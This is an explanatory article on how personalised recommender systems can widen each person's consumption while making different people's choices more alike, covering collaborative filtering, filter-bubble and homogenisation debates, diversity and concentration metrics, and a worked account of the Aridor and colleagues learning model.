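# Recommender systems as coordinators of consumption: why personalised suggestions can make people's choices more alike

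## What recommender systems do and why sameness is a puzzle

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will value and shows or ranks items accordingly. These systems order the films on a streaming service's homepage, the products in an online shop, the songs in a playlist and the posts in a social-media feed. Researchers built early versions in the 1990s, when online discussion boards had more posts than anyone could read, and Amazon and later Netflix put the technique to large-scale commercial use. Economists and computer scientists have argued ever since about how recommendation affects the variety of things people consume. A recurring and seemingly contradictory result is that a recommender can widen the range of what each person consumes while making different people's consumption more alike.

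### Choosing one film from thousands

A subscriber looking for a film on a streaming service has thousands of titles to choose from, most of which she has never heard of. Consumer research described in *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), an account from inside the company, suggests that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. The rest of the catalogue is effectively unavailable to her that evening.

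More patience would help her only up to a point, because a film is an experience good, meaning she can't tell what it is worth to her until she has watched it. The idea goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying from qualities that only use reveals. His 1974 paper *Advertising as Information* restated the distinction, using the style of a dress and the taste of canned tuna as examples. She can check a film's cast, running time and trailer in advance, but she has to watch it to find out whether it will bore her.

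A tuna buyer who picks badly can switch brands next week, and Nelson saw the choice to buy again or not as the consumer's main influence over sellers. A film viewer gets less out of this kind of lesson, since few people want to see the same film again straight away, but she can use it to guess whether she would like similar films. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) builds both facts into a model of how people choose: a user enjoys an item only the first time, and trying it teaches her more about similar items but very little about dissimilar ones. Someone who liked *John Wick* can make a fair guess about the sequel but has learned almost nothing about a slow family drama from a country whose films she has never seen.

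The studio's publicity will not tell her whether she will like the film. Nelson pointed out that a claim such as "most soothing" for a stomach remedy carries no information, since the maker of the least soothing remedy has the same reason to print it. The reactions of people who have already watched the film are far more useful to her, and a recommender system collects and sorts many more of these reactions than a circle of friends could.

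### How other people's choices become a personal list

Most current systems work in two steps, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes for both online shops and social media. First, a model trained on the past behaviour of many users scores each candidate item by estimating how likely a particular user is to click on it, buy it or watch it. The software then displays the highest-scoring items in descending order.

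Many of the scores come from collaborative filtering, which means recommending to a person what people with similar histories chose. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) gives an early and clear example from Usenet, the network of discussion groups that predated the web. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the paper illustrates the arithmetic with four readers. Ken's past ratings rise and fall with Meg's (a correlation of +1), tend to run opposite to Lee's, and bear no relation to Nan's (a correlation of 0). Meg then rates a new article high and Lee rates it low. The program predicts Ken's score with a weighted average. Both ratings raise his score, because Ken tends to like what Lee dislikes. Nan's predicted score is lower, at 3.75, because she has partly agreed with Lee in the past, so Lee's low rating offsets some of the effect of Meg's high one.

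The method doesn't need anyone to describe the article or Ken's taste in words. Ken and Nan receive different predictions from the same two ratings because the method weights those ratings differently for each reader. If nobody has rated an article, the method makes no prediction for it.

Later systems have kept the same idea but changed the data and methods. GroupLens needed explicit ratings, whereas by 2015 Netflix was recording what each member watched, on which device and at what time of day, along with the recommendations a member saw and did not play. Many systems now learn a short list of numbers for every user and every item from the whole history of interactions, rather than comparing users pair by pair. They predict a match when a user's list fits an item's. The Netflix homepage that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. A member will look at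 only 20 of these 3,000 or fewer places, so the ordering matters much more than the size of the catalogue.

Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that members watched more than 97 billion hours between January and June, which works out to over half a billion hours a day. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who were all Netflix employees at the time, attribute approximately 80% of that viewing to the recommender system. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt gave the same percentage in 2015 and attributed the other 20% to search.

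The 80% figure records how members arrived at what they watched, but it doesn't measure what they would have done with a cruder system. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses Netflix viewing data and a statistical model of viewers' choices to estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix replaced its recommender with one that ranks by popularity. Most of the viewing hours would therefore remain. Whether people's choices become more alike is a separate question, which depends on the titles that fill those hours.

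### The common part and the private part

Much of the argument about sameness depends on splitting an item's worth in two. Some of what makes a film good is good for nearly everybody: a competent script, actors who can act. Economists call that part the common value. The rest, the private value, is particular to one viewer, who may love submarines or be unable to sit through a musical. In the 2019 model Aridor and colleagues simply add the two:

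worth to this viewer = private part + β × common part

The number β (beta) sets the weight of the common part. At β = 0, viewers have nothing in common, so other people's opinions are useless as a guide. When β is large, everyone has nearly the same ranking.

Suppose a thriller has a common part of 3, a documentary has a common part of 1, and β is 1. One viewer dislikes violence (a private part of −1 for the thriller) and is fond of documentaries (+2), so the thriller is worth 2 to him and the documentary 3. A second viewer enjoys thrillers (+1) and has no feelings about documentaries (0), so the thriller is worth 4 to her and the documentary 1. The documentary is the better choice for him and the thriller for her. If β rises to 2, the thriller and documentary are worth 5 and 4 to the first viewer and 7 and 2 to the second, so the thriller is now the better choice for both, although their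 private tastes haven't changed. When much of the value is common, people who choose well will therefore make some of the same choices, and overlap alone is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

The Netflix model uses nearly the same split, with a baseline popularity for each title plus a taste term that varies from viewer to viewer. The two models differ in what the recommender can learn. In the 2019 model, the system learns the common part from other users' data but never learns the private part. The user supplies her own beliefs about that part, and the system combines them with its own information. In the Netflix model, a better algorithm is one that identifies more of the viewers whose private taste favours a less popular title. Collaborative filtering as GroupLens practised it is closer to the Netflix model, since Meg's ratings carry information about Ken's particular taste. The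 2019 assumption is best read as a simplification that isolates one effect, and it is unclear how much of that effect would remain in a system that predicts private taste well.

Even a very personal list, though, has a shared element. In 2015, Netflix's general-purpose ranking algorithm ordered the catalogue separately for each member, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that it worked better when mixed with "a pretty healthy dose" of unpersonalised popularity, which is the same for every member.

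### Two opposite worries

Public alarm about recommendation has taken two forms, and on the face of it they cannot both be right.

The older and better-known worry is that personalisation isolates people. In 1994 Resnick and colleagues wondered whether filtering by like-minded readers would break the "global village" into small tribes, though they thought some splitting inevitable and even desirable, given how much there was to read. The American activist and writer Eli Pariser gave the worry its lasting name in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A filter bubble, in his account, is the "unique universe of information" that prediction software builds around each person from what that person, and people like them, seem to enjoy. Pariser thought three things about it were new. The bubble is invisible, because users don't see the criteria. People don't choose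 to enter it, as they do when they turn on a partisan news channel. And each person is alone in it, whereas even a cable channel devoted to golf has other viewers who share a frame of reference. Pariser called the result a centrifugal force "pulling us apart".

The idea of a filter bubble combines two claims, that what each person consumes gets narrower and that it gets less like what everybody else consumes. The first can be true without the second. In a town where everyone watches only detective series, each person's habits are narrow, but they are the same as everyone else's. Researchers also use the term loosely. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, published by Albert, Leysen and colleagues in May 2026, examined 40 empirical studies and found that the term covered three different phenomena: a bubble in what the algorithm exposes people to, a narrowing of what people do, and a reinforcement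 of the preferences they already hold. That partly explains why the studies disagree.

The opposite worry is that recommendation makes everyone the same. Its best-known recent advocate is Kyle Chayka, a writer for the *New Yorker* and the author of *Filterworld* (2024). In an interview with the American radio programme *Fresh Air*, published in Michigan Public's *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), Chayka argued that feeds favour whatever people are unlikely to click away from, and that a steady supply of tolerable, unsurprising material flattens taste. His example is the café with white subway tiles and a fiddle-leaf fig that a visitor can now find in almost any city. NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, quotes him from the same conversation as saying that feeds have guided people into "conforming to each other". Part of his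 complaint is about producers, such as musicians who put the catchy part of a song at the start because that is where listeners decide whether to stay. If he is right, culture would grow more uniform even if every listener chose independently.

Chayka also says that feeds atomise people, but he means this differently from Pariser. People can't see each other's feeds, so a viewer doesn't know how many others are enjoying the same series. Millions of people could be watching one programme, each thinking they were its only fan.

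Pariser reasons from how the software works and from anecdotes, such as one about a friend who got investment news about the oil company BP without being a stockbroker, and Chayka writes as a critic. Neither offers measurements. Researchers who did measure have found support for both sides, sometimes within one study. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) use "diversity paradox" for the pattern in which recommendation makes individual consumption more varied and collective consumption less so. They contrast this with studies that find individual consumption narrowing, and consider it poorly understood whether the conflict reflects a genuine trade-off, differences between kinds of product, or the way researchers measure variety.

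### The puzzle

Pariser's prediction at least follows naturally from the technology. People differ and the software fits a list to each of them, so the lists should differ and people's choices should become less alike. It is harder to explain how lists fitted to individuals can make many people's choices more alike.

Netflix's own early evidence seems to make the puzzle even harder, but it comes from comparing members' personalised rankings with a popularity ranking, which would show everyone the same titles. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt measured how widely viewing spreads over the catalogue. At the position in the ranking where the typical play occurs, the personalised rankings scored roughly four times as high as the popularity ranking. Nearly any tailored list would look varied beside a list that is the same for everyone. A comparison with people who get no recommendations can give the opposite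 result.

In the 2019 model of Aridor and colleagues, viewers without recommendations stay close to what they already know they like, which differs from viewer to viewer. A recommender gives all of them the same information about which films are generally good. This draws them away from what is familiar and, because the information is shared, leads many of them to the same films without any agreement among them.

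## Three ways to measure variety, and how they are linked

In the explanation by Aridor and colleagues, each viewer watches a wider range of films, but different viewers watch more of the same ones. Each effect needs its own measure. Within-user diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and across-user similarity is how much different people's consumption overlaps. Researchers often add concentration, which is how much of total demand goes to a few items. Barlacchi and colleagues note that all three measures are widely used but that studies often pick only one. "Diversity" can refer to any of them, so two studies can both report that recommendation raised or lowered diversity while measuring different things.

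### Eight films on a ring

A small example keeps the measures apart. Aridor and colleagues place the items of their model on a ring, where neighbours are similar and no item sits at an edge. The distance between items n and m is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round:

d(n, m) = min(|m − n|, N − |m − n|)

Here N is the number of items. With eight films, film 1 is one step from films 2 and 8, and four steps from film 5, the greatest possible distance. The ring gives "similar" an exact meaning, though real films do not lie on a circle.

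Suppose four people watch two films each. Here are four possible outcomes, with the scores that the rest of the section explains.

| Arrangement | Who watches what | Distance between a person's two films | Mean Jaccard index | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B | {1,5} for everyone | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,7}, {4,8} | 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
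| D | {1,2} for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In A, all four people keep to their own stretch of the ring and no two share a film, which is a small example of Pariser's filter bubble. A recommender could produce B by recommending films 1 and 5 to all four people as the best in the catalogue. Moving from A to B widens each person's range from one step to four, but everyone ends up with the same two films. Moving from A to C widens each person's range just as much, and still no two people share a film. D is the town where everyone watches only detective series, so each person's range is narrow and everyone's choices are alike.

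The distance column does not separate B from C, and the Jaccard column does not separate B from D, so a study that reports only one of them will miss either the widening or the sameness.

### Measuring one person's range

The distance column is the simplest case of mean pairwise distance. For someone who has watched more than two films, the analyst takes every pair of them, measures each distance and averages:

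mean pairwise distance = sum of d(n, m) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

If a person watched films 1, 2 and 5, the distances between the pairs are 1, 4 and 3, which average about 2.67. Aridor and colleagues also divide by the size of the catalogue, which turns the 1 and 4 in the table into 0.125 and 0.5.

Analysts have to construct distances between real films from genres, tags, plot summaries or viewing patterns, and the choice matters. In *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach report studies in which more than 500 people judged how varied lists of films or recipes were. For both films and recipes, they found a version of the measure that agreed well with people's judgements, but a version that worked for one did not necessarily work for the other. They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants agreed unanimously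 on whether two films were similar for 62% of the pairs, while the best of three similarity formulas reached a precision of only 0.55. They complain that most published work picks a distance without checking it against people's perceptions.

Shannon entropy avoids distances by sorting items into categories. If p is the share of a person's consumption that falls in each category, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

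with the sum running over the categories. Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks*, explain it as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which category a randomly drawn item belongs to. A viewer who watches only comedies has an entropy of 0. An even split between two genres gives 1 bit and an even split among four gives 2, whereas a 90–10 split between two genres gives only 0.47.

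Those authors separate three properties that people mean by diversity: variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the types are from each other). Entropy reflects variety and balance but ignores disparity. Suppose films 1 and 2 on the ring form one genre, 3 and 4 the next, and so on. Someone who watches {1,2} has a genre entropy of 0 and someone who watches {2,3} has 1 bit, although both have watched two neighbouring films. Someone who watches {1,5} also has 1 bit, although those films are on opposite sides of the ring.

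Changing how finely items are categorised can also reverse a result. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers choosing toys from Amazon data over 15 rounds of recommendation. When they sorted the toys into 41 categories, the lists from one of their four recommenders became less varied. With 191 categories, the same recommender's lists became about 50% more varied. Their entropy measure also describes what the system showed people rather than what they chose, which matters whenever users ignore most of what they see.

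### Measuring overlap between people

The usual measure of across-user similarity is the Jaccard index. For two people u and v,

J(u, v) = number of items both took ÷ number of items at least one of them took

If one person watched films 1 and 2 and another watched films 2 and 3, they share one of the three films watched between them, so their Jaccard index is 1/3. Identical sets give 1, and sets with nothing in common give 0. Aridor and colleagues average the index over every pair of users.

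Some overlap arises by chance, and smaller catalogues produce more of it. Two people who each pick 20 titles at random from 200 will share two on average, but if they pick from 10,000, they will share 0.04. Barlacchi and colleagues found much higher average similarity among Amazon shoppers, with 1,448 items in the data, than among users of the music service Last.fm, with 9,254 artists. They attributed the difference to the larger and more scattered choice of music. An index of 0.05 can therefore be high on one service and unremarkable on another, so only comparisons within the same catalogue mean much.

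*Recommender Systems* (2012), a review of the field, describes an older form of the same idea. It defines inter-user diversity as the share of places in two users' recommendation lists that the lists do not have in common, averaged over pairs of users. This equals one minus the average overlap. Anwar and colleagues, discussed below, use the same term for something quite different.

The entropy of everybody's pooled choices is a poor guide to how varied each person's choices are. With each film as its own category, arrangements A and C both have a pooled entropy of 3 bits, though each person's choices range four times as widely in C. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026), a study of people choosing films with help from a group of AI agents, reports correlations of at most 0.15 between the pooled entropy and measures of each participant's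 own variety, none statistically significant.

### Measuring concentration

Economists who study monopoly have long used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, whose squared shares add up to 2,600 on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. With shares written as fractions, the same market scores 0.26 and a monopoly scores 1. For films, a title's share is its fraction of all viewings. In arrangement A, each film has one of the eight viewings, so the HHI is 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125. In B, two films each have half the viewings, so the HHI is 0.5.

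As Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues point out, the HHI is also the probability that two random draws are of the same type, which here means two viewings of the same film.

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, compares every item with every other:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| ÷ (2N² × average s)

where sᵢ is the number of times people took item i. Equal demand for every item gives 0, and values near 1 mean that a few items take nearly everything. In arrangement B, two films have four viewers each and six have none, and the coefficient is 0.75.

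That 0.75 depends on the six films that nobody watched. If the catalogue consisted only of films 1 and 5, the same behaviour would give a Gini of 0, and in a catalogue of 100 films it would give 0.98. The HHI would be 0.5 every time. Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues require that a diversity measure stay the same when an empty type is added. For example, a bookcase's diversity should not change because someone invents the category "dictionaries" and puts no books in it. The HHI meets this requirement and the Gini coefficient does not, so adding thousands of unwatched titles raises a platform's Gini even if no viewer changes her habits.

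Barlacchi and colleagues also apply the Gini coefficient to single users. They compute it only over the items a person has consumed, so it measures how evenly she divides her repeat plays. Everyone in all four arrangements would score 0, and so would someone who played one song on a loop for a year. For one of the recommenders they simulated on Last.fm data, the individual coefficient improved although listeners were only spreading their plays differently over music they already had. Barlacchi and colleagues warn against interpreting this improvement as exploration.

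### Why overlap and concentration rise together

In the ring table the HHI moves in step with the Jaccard index, and some short algebra explains why. Let I people each take T different items, and let cᵢ be the number of people who took item i. There are I × T choices in all, so item i has a share of cᵢ/(I·T), and

HHI = Σ cᵢ² ÷ (I·T)²

Now count how often two people share an item. Counting (u, v) and (v, u) separately, cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) pairs of people have item i in common. Adding this up over all items gives Σcᵢ² − Σcᵢ. The first sum is (I·T)² × HHI, from the formula above, and the second is simply the I·T choices. Dividing by the number of pairs, I(I − 1), gives the average number of items that two people share:

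mean overlap = T(I·T·HHI − 1) ÷ (I − 1)

For arrangement A this is 2 × (8 × 0.125 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0. For B it is 2 × (8 × 0.5 − 1) ÷ 3 = 2, meaning that each pair of people shares both films. In a large population the formula is close to T² × HHI. If a million people each watch 20 titles and the HHI is 0.002, as it would be with 500 equally popular titles, two people share 0.8 titles on average.

Ferrari Dacrema, in *Demonstrating the Equivalence of List Based and Aggregate Metrics* (2021), proved the same relation for recommendation lists of equal length. The average overlap between lists depends only on how many lists contain each item, so it can be calculated without knowing which user received which items. This also saves a great deal of computing, since comparing every pair of users is impractical on all but small datasets.

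When T stays fixed, average overlap can't rise unless demand concentrates, so a study that reports a rise in both mean overlap and the HHI has one finding, not two. Likewise, a platform that spreads its demand over more titles will make people's choices less alike even if it ignores individual taste. Ferrari Dacrema notes that random recommendations maximise the measure that earlier researchers had called "personalization".

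Both quantities depend mostly on the most popular titles. A thousand obscure titles with 0.01% of viewing each account for a tenth of all viewing but add only 0.00001 to the HHI, while a single title with a tenth of viewing adds 0.01. A recommender could therefore eliminate viewing of most niche titles and barely change either number, provided the lost viewing went to other fairly small titles.

### Where the link breaks

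The identity is exact for the number of shared items but only approximate for the mean Jaccard index. Two people who each have T items and share q of them have a Jaccard index of q/(2T − q), so each additional shared item raises the index by more than the last. Suppose four people watch films {1,2}, {1,2}, {3,4} and {3,4}, and another four watch {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. Every film has two viewers in each group, so both groups have an HHI of 0.25 and a mean overlap of two-thirds of a film. But the mean Jaccard index is 0.33 for the first group and 0.22 for the second.

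The gap becomes much larger when a study compares each person only with her nearest neighbour, the user most like her. In the paired case everyone has an exact double and the index is 1, while in the chain it is 1/3. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) compared each simulated user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, and then with random partners. They report that, in the first comparison, matrix factorisation (which learns a short list of numbers for each user and item) and content filtering (which matches item labels to a user's profile) made users alike to a comparable degree, even though matrix factorisation spread demand more unequally. Each user took one item per step and never repeated one, so the conditions for the identity held. The mismatch most likely comes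 from pairing neighbours or from using the Gini coefficient. With random partners, content filtering made users less alike than matrix factorisation did, as the identity would lead us to expect.

The link fails when people consume the same item repeatedly. If one person in arrangement A plays film 1 ten times and every other viewing stays the same, the HHI rises from 0.125 to 0.37 while the overlap stays at zero. This is common in music. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation on Last.fm histories, the top tracks gained plays almost entirely from people who already listened to them. The researchers therefore count an item's distinct users separately from its total plays, and the formula should use the number of distinct users.

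A recommender that gets people to watch more can also raise overlap with no change in concentration. If each of the four people on the ring watches four films, and each film has two viewers, the HHI is still 0.125, but two people share 1.33 films on average, up from none. Differences in how much people consume at a given moment matter less, because the formula for shared items still holds if T stands for the average number taken. The Jaccard index is more sensitive to these differences, because a heavy viewer's long list enlarges the denominator. If one person watches {1,2,3,4} and the others watch {1}, {2} and {3,4}, the HHI and the mean overlap are the same as for the paired viewers, but the mean Jaccard index falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

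Using the Gini coefficient instead of the HHI can reverse a comparison. Suppose ten people each watch two films from a catalogue of eleven. In the first case, everybody watches the same blockbuster and one other film that nobody else watches. In the second, five films get four viewers each and the other six get none.

| Pattern of viewing | Gini | HHI | Mean number of films shared |
|---|---|---|---|
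| One blockbuster, ten small films | 0.41 | 0.275 | 1 |
| Five equally popular films, six unwatched | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

By the Gini coefficient, demand is more concentrated on the five films, yet people have more in common when they share the blockbuster.

### Splitting variety into two parts

In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) derive two kinds of diversity from variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They represent each item's genre as a number on a line, so each user has an average genre and a spread around it. Intra-user diversity is the mean of the users' individual variances. Inter-user diversity is the variance of the users' averages, which shows how far apart their typical tastes are.

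When everyone consumes the same number of items, the average variance within each user's consumption and the variance between users' averages add up to the total variance of all consumption pooled together. An item's distance from the overall average is its distance from the user's own average plus that average's distance from the overall one. Squaring this sum and averaging over all items gives the two variances plus a cross term, which is zero because each user's deviations from their own average cancel out. If one person watches fifty films and another watches two, the pooled variance gives the first person 25 times the weight, so the two variances add up to it only if the analyst weights users in the same way. In Anwar and colleagues' simulation, every user takes one item per round, so the condition holds.

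To apply this to the eight films, cut the ring between 8 and 1 and lay it out as a line.

| Arrangement | Inter-user | Intra-user | Total | Filter-bubble ratio | Homogeneity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.25 | 4 | 5.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |

In A and C each film has exactly one viewer, so the total variance is 5.25 in both. Each person's variance rises from 0.25 in A to 4 in C, so the variance of the averages must fall by the same 3.75. When the total is fixed, more variety within each person's viewing always brings people's averages closer together. This part of the trade-off is arithmetic and would appear whatever the recommender did, as long as each film's audience stayed the same size. Two people in C can have similar averages with no films in common. For example, someone who watches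 a farce and a tragedy has the same average as someone who watches two bittersweet comedies.

Ecologists split entropy in a similar way. In *Generalization of the Partitioning of Shannon Diversity*, Marcon, Scotti and colleagues (2014) divide the diversity of a whole region into diversity within communities and diversity between them. If people are the communities and the four ring genres are the species, the pooled entropy is 2 bits in both A and C. In A, all of it comes from differences between people, while in C one of the two bits comes from variety within each person's choices.

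The last two columns hold measures that Anwar and colleagues build from their two parts. The filter-bubble ratio is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, so it is high when people are narrow and far apart. Albert and colleagues class the study as one about the narrowing of users' behaviour, but the ratio would also rise if nobody narrowed and people's averages merely drifted apart. The homogeneity index is

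homogeneity = 1 ÷ √(inter-user² + intra-user²)

Unlike the Jaccard index, this index rises when each person's consumption is narrow. Everyone watches the same two films in both B and D, so their overlap is identical, but D scores 4 and B scores 0.25. C scores almost the same as B, although no two people in C watch the same film. The index mainly measures how tightly all consumption clusters on the line. Across the seven simulated recommenders, its correlation with the inverse of the standard deviation of all consumption was 0.93.

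For this reason, their results don't translate directly into those of Aridor and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the earlier measure of homogeneity roughly corresponds to intra-user diversity divided by inter-user diversity. But between A and C that ratio rises from 0.05 to 3.2, while the mean Jaccard index, which Aridor and colleagues computed, stays at zero.

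## How shared information widens each person's choices and aligns them

The 2019 model of Aridor and colleagues describes how people make choices. From a few assumptions about what viewers know and how they learn, it produces both a wider range of choices for each person and more overlap between people. Aridor and colleagues wanted to explain a finding from a 2014 field study by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, that people's film viewing narrowed over time even without recommendations.

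### What a viewer expects

A viewer does not know in advance either the private part of an item's value or the common part, which has weight β. Her belief about each item is a bell curve, with an expected value and a variance that measures how wrong the expectation could be. Viewers start with different expectations of the same item because they come from different backgrounds. In the model, these differing expectations are random numbers, independent across viewers and items, and concern only the private part. Every viewer initially expects the common part of every item to be zero, so nobody yet has a reason to think that one film is generally better than another.

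Each viewer always picks the untried item that looks best to her at that moment. A hundred viewers would therefore begin by spreading out across the catalogue, each following her private guesses.

### What one film teaches about others

Trying an item reveals its value exactly. It also changes the viewer's beliefs about other items, because the values of nearby items on the ring correlate:

correlation between items n and m = ρ^d(n, m)

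Here d(n, m) is the number of steps between the items, and ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between items two steps apart. At ρ = 0.9, even items ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.35. At ρ = 0, a viewer who likes one film learns nothing from that about any other.

Suppose the first item she tries is n, and its value turns out to be y. Her beliefs about another item m, which is d steps away, become

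new expectation of m = old expectation of m + ρ^d × (y − old expectation of n)

new variance of m = σ² × (1 − ρ^2d)

where σ² is the variance she started with. Her expectations change only if item n surprises her. A film that is exactly as good as she expected leaves them alone. The variance falls whether she liked the film or not, and it falls most for close neighbours.

After several items the rule takes a matrix form:

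new expectations = old expectations + Σ(untried, tried) × Σ(tried, tried)⁻¹ × surprises

Σ holds the covariances between items. The inverse keeps her from counting the same evidence twice. If she disliked two very similar films, the second adds little to what she already knew about a third.

### Narrowing without a recommender

Variance matters because most people dislike a gamble. Aridor and colleagues use the utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−γx), in which γ (gamma) sets how strongly a viewer dislikes risk. With bell-curve beliefs, this gives every item a simple score, which is the sure amount she would accept instead of the item:

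score = expected value − ½ × γ × variance

At γ = 0, an item's score depends only on its expected value. At γ = 1, an item with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1 scores −0.5.

Aridor and colleagues illustrate the effect with a ring of four items, numbered 0 to 3, and set ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Items 1 and 3 are next to item 0, and item 2 is opposite it. The viewer expects 0 from every item, so she has no reason to prefer one, and she happens to start with item 0.

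| Value of item 0 | Expected value of items 1 and 3 | Expected value of item 2 | Variance of items 1 and 3 | Variance of item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 15/16 |
| −0.5 | −1/4 | −1/8 | 3/4 | 15/16 |

If a consumer liked item 0, its neighbours have a higher expected value and a lower variance than other items, so she chooses one of them next, regardless of how much she minds risk.

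If she disliked it, the two considerations conflict. She now expects to like the neighbours less than item 2, but she is more certain about them. The neighbours score −0.25 − 0.375γ and item 2 scores about −0.125 − 0.469γ, so the scores are equal at γ = 4/3. Below that value she crosses the ring to item 2. Above it she chooses a neighbour of the film she just disliked, much as a traveller in a strange town may return to a mediocre chain restaurant because it is predictable.

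The same algebra gives the threshold for any bad experience y on this ring:

threshold = 2|y| ÷ (σ² × ρ × (1 + ρ))

If the film is twice as bad, the level of caution above which viewers stay nearby rises to 8/3. Raising ρ to 0.9 lowers that level to about 0.58, because viewers then learn a great deal about neighbouring films from the first one.

Good experiences therefore keep everyone close to where they started, and bad ones lead only people who can tolerate some risk to move away. Pariser blamed personalisation for this sort of narrowing, but here it happens without any software.

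### How a shared fact aligns two people

The model's recommender ranks items for each viewer by adding each item's exact common value to the viewer's own expectations, so the lists are personal but the new information in them is the same for everyone.

An invented example on the same ring shows the effect. Ann and Ben each choose two items, and β is 1. For simplicity, neither is risk-averse or learns anything between the two choices. The recommender reveals that the common value is 0.6 for items 0 and 2 and 0 for items 1 and 3.

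| | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Choices, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's own expectations | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0, 1 |
| Ben's own expectations | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2, 3 |
| Ann, with the common value | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0, 2 |
| Ben, with the common value | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2, 0 |

On their own, Ann and Ben each choose two neighbouring items on the ring, and their choices don't overlap. Once both know the common value, they choose the same two items, which lie on opposite sides of the ring. The distance between each person's two items doubles from one step to two, and the Jaccard index of their choices rises from 0 to 1.

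The recommender ranks the items 0, 2, 1, 3 for Ann and 2, 0, 3, 1 for Ben, so their lists differ at every position. If each chose only one item, their choices would not overlap. The overlap appears with the second choice, when each has already taken a personal favourite and moves on to something that is good for everyone.

The result depends on the weight β on the common part. Ann switches from item 1 to item 2 only if the common part adds more than 0.3, and Ben's switch needs the same amount. If β were 0.4, the common part would add 0.24 and both would choose as before.

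The effect also depends on where the good items are. Suppose the common value of 0.6 belongs to items 0 and 1. Ann keeps her original pair, and Ben, whose totals are now 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, moves to the same pair. Their choices overlap completely again, but neither person's range has widened. Shared information is enough to align people, but it widens their choices only if it reveals good items outside the part of the catalogue they would have explored anyway.

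### What the simulation found

When users learn between choices and the catalogue is large, the model is too complicated to solve on paper, so Aridor and colleagues simulated it. Each simulated user chose 20 items from 200. The researchers ran 100 populations of 100 users for every combination of settings, with γ from 0 to 5, ρ from 0 to 0.9, β from 0 to 5 and five levels of σ. They report that catalogues of 100 and 500 items gave qualitatively similar results.

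The paper compared three conditions. Users with no recommendation relied on their starting beliefs and their own experience. Users with recommendation also knew the items' common values. Users with full information, which the paper calls the oracle condition, always got the remaining item that was best for them, counting both its common and private value.

The distance between consecutive choices did not differ across the three conditions at ρ = 0, when users could learn nothing from neighbouring items. At higher values of ρ, users without recommendation made the shortest moves, and their moves got shorter over time. Raising ρ or γ made this narrowing worse. Fully informed users moved further with each choice, probably because they took the best cluster of items first and then had to look elsewhere. Recommendation lengthened users' moves, but not to the level of full information.

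The distance between all pairs of items a user consumed followed the same pattern. When ρ was above 0, it fell in all three conditions, and most without recommendation. Some narrowing is sensible in this model because good items cluster when similar items have similar values, so even a user who knew everything would choose several from the same cluster. Users without recommendation narrow their choices more than that because they keep returning to the first good region they find.

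Recommendation made different users' choices more alike. The mean Jaccard index was highest with recommendation, lower with full information and lowest with no recommendation. It rose with β, as expected when people have more in common. At β = 0 any overlap is due to chance, which gives an index of about 0.05 when each user chooses 20 of 200 items.

With recommendation, overlap fell as ρ rose. The common values still drew users towards the same parts of the ring, but their private tastes then kept each of them in a smaller area. Without recommendation, overlap rose slightly with ρ, probably because at high ρ a few good experiences are enough to show a user which regions are generally good, so people find some of the same places on their own.

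### Why partial information aligns people more than full information

Users' choices are most alike when they have only partial information. Fully informed users know the common values and also know their own tastes exactly, and those tastes lead them to different choices. Users with recommendations have accurate information about the common values but only a rough guess about their own tastes, so the common values count for more in their rankings than in their real preferences.

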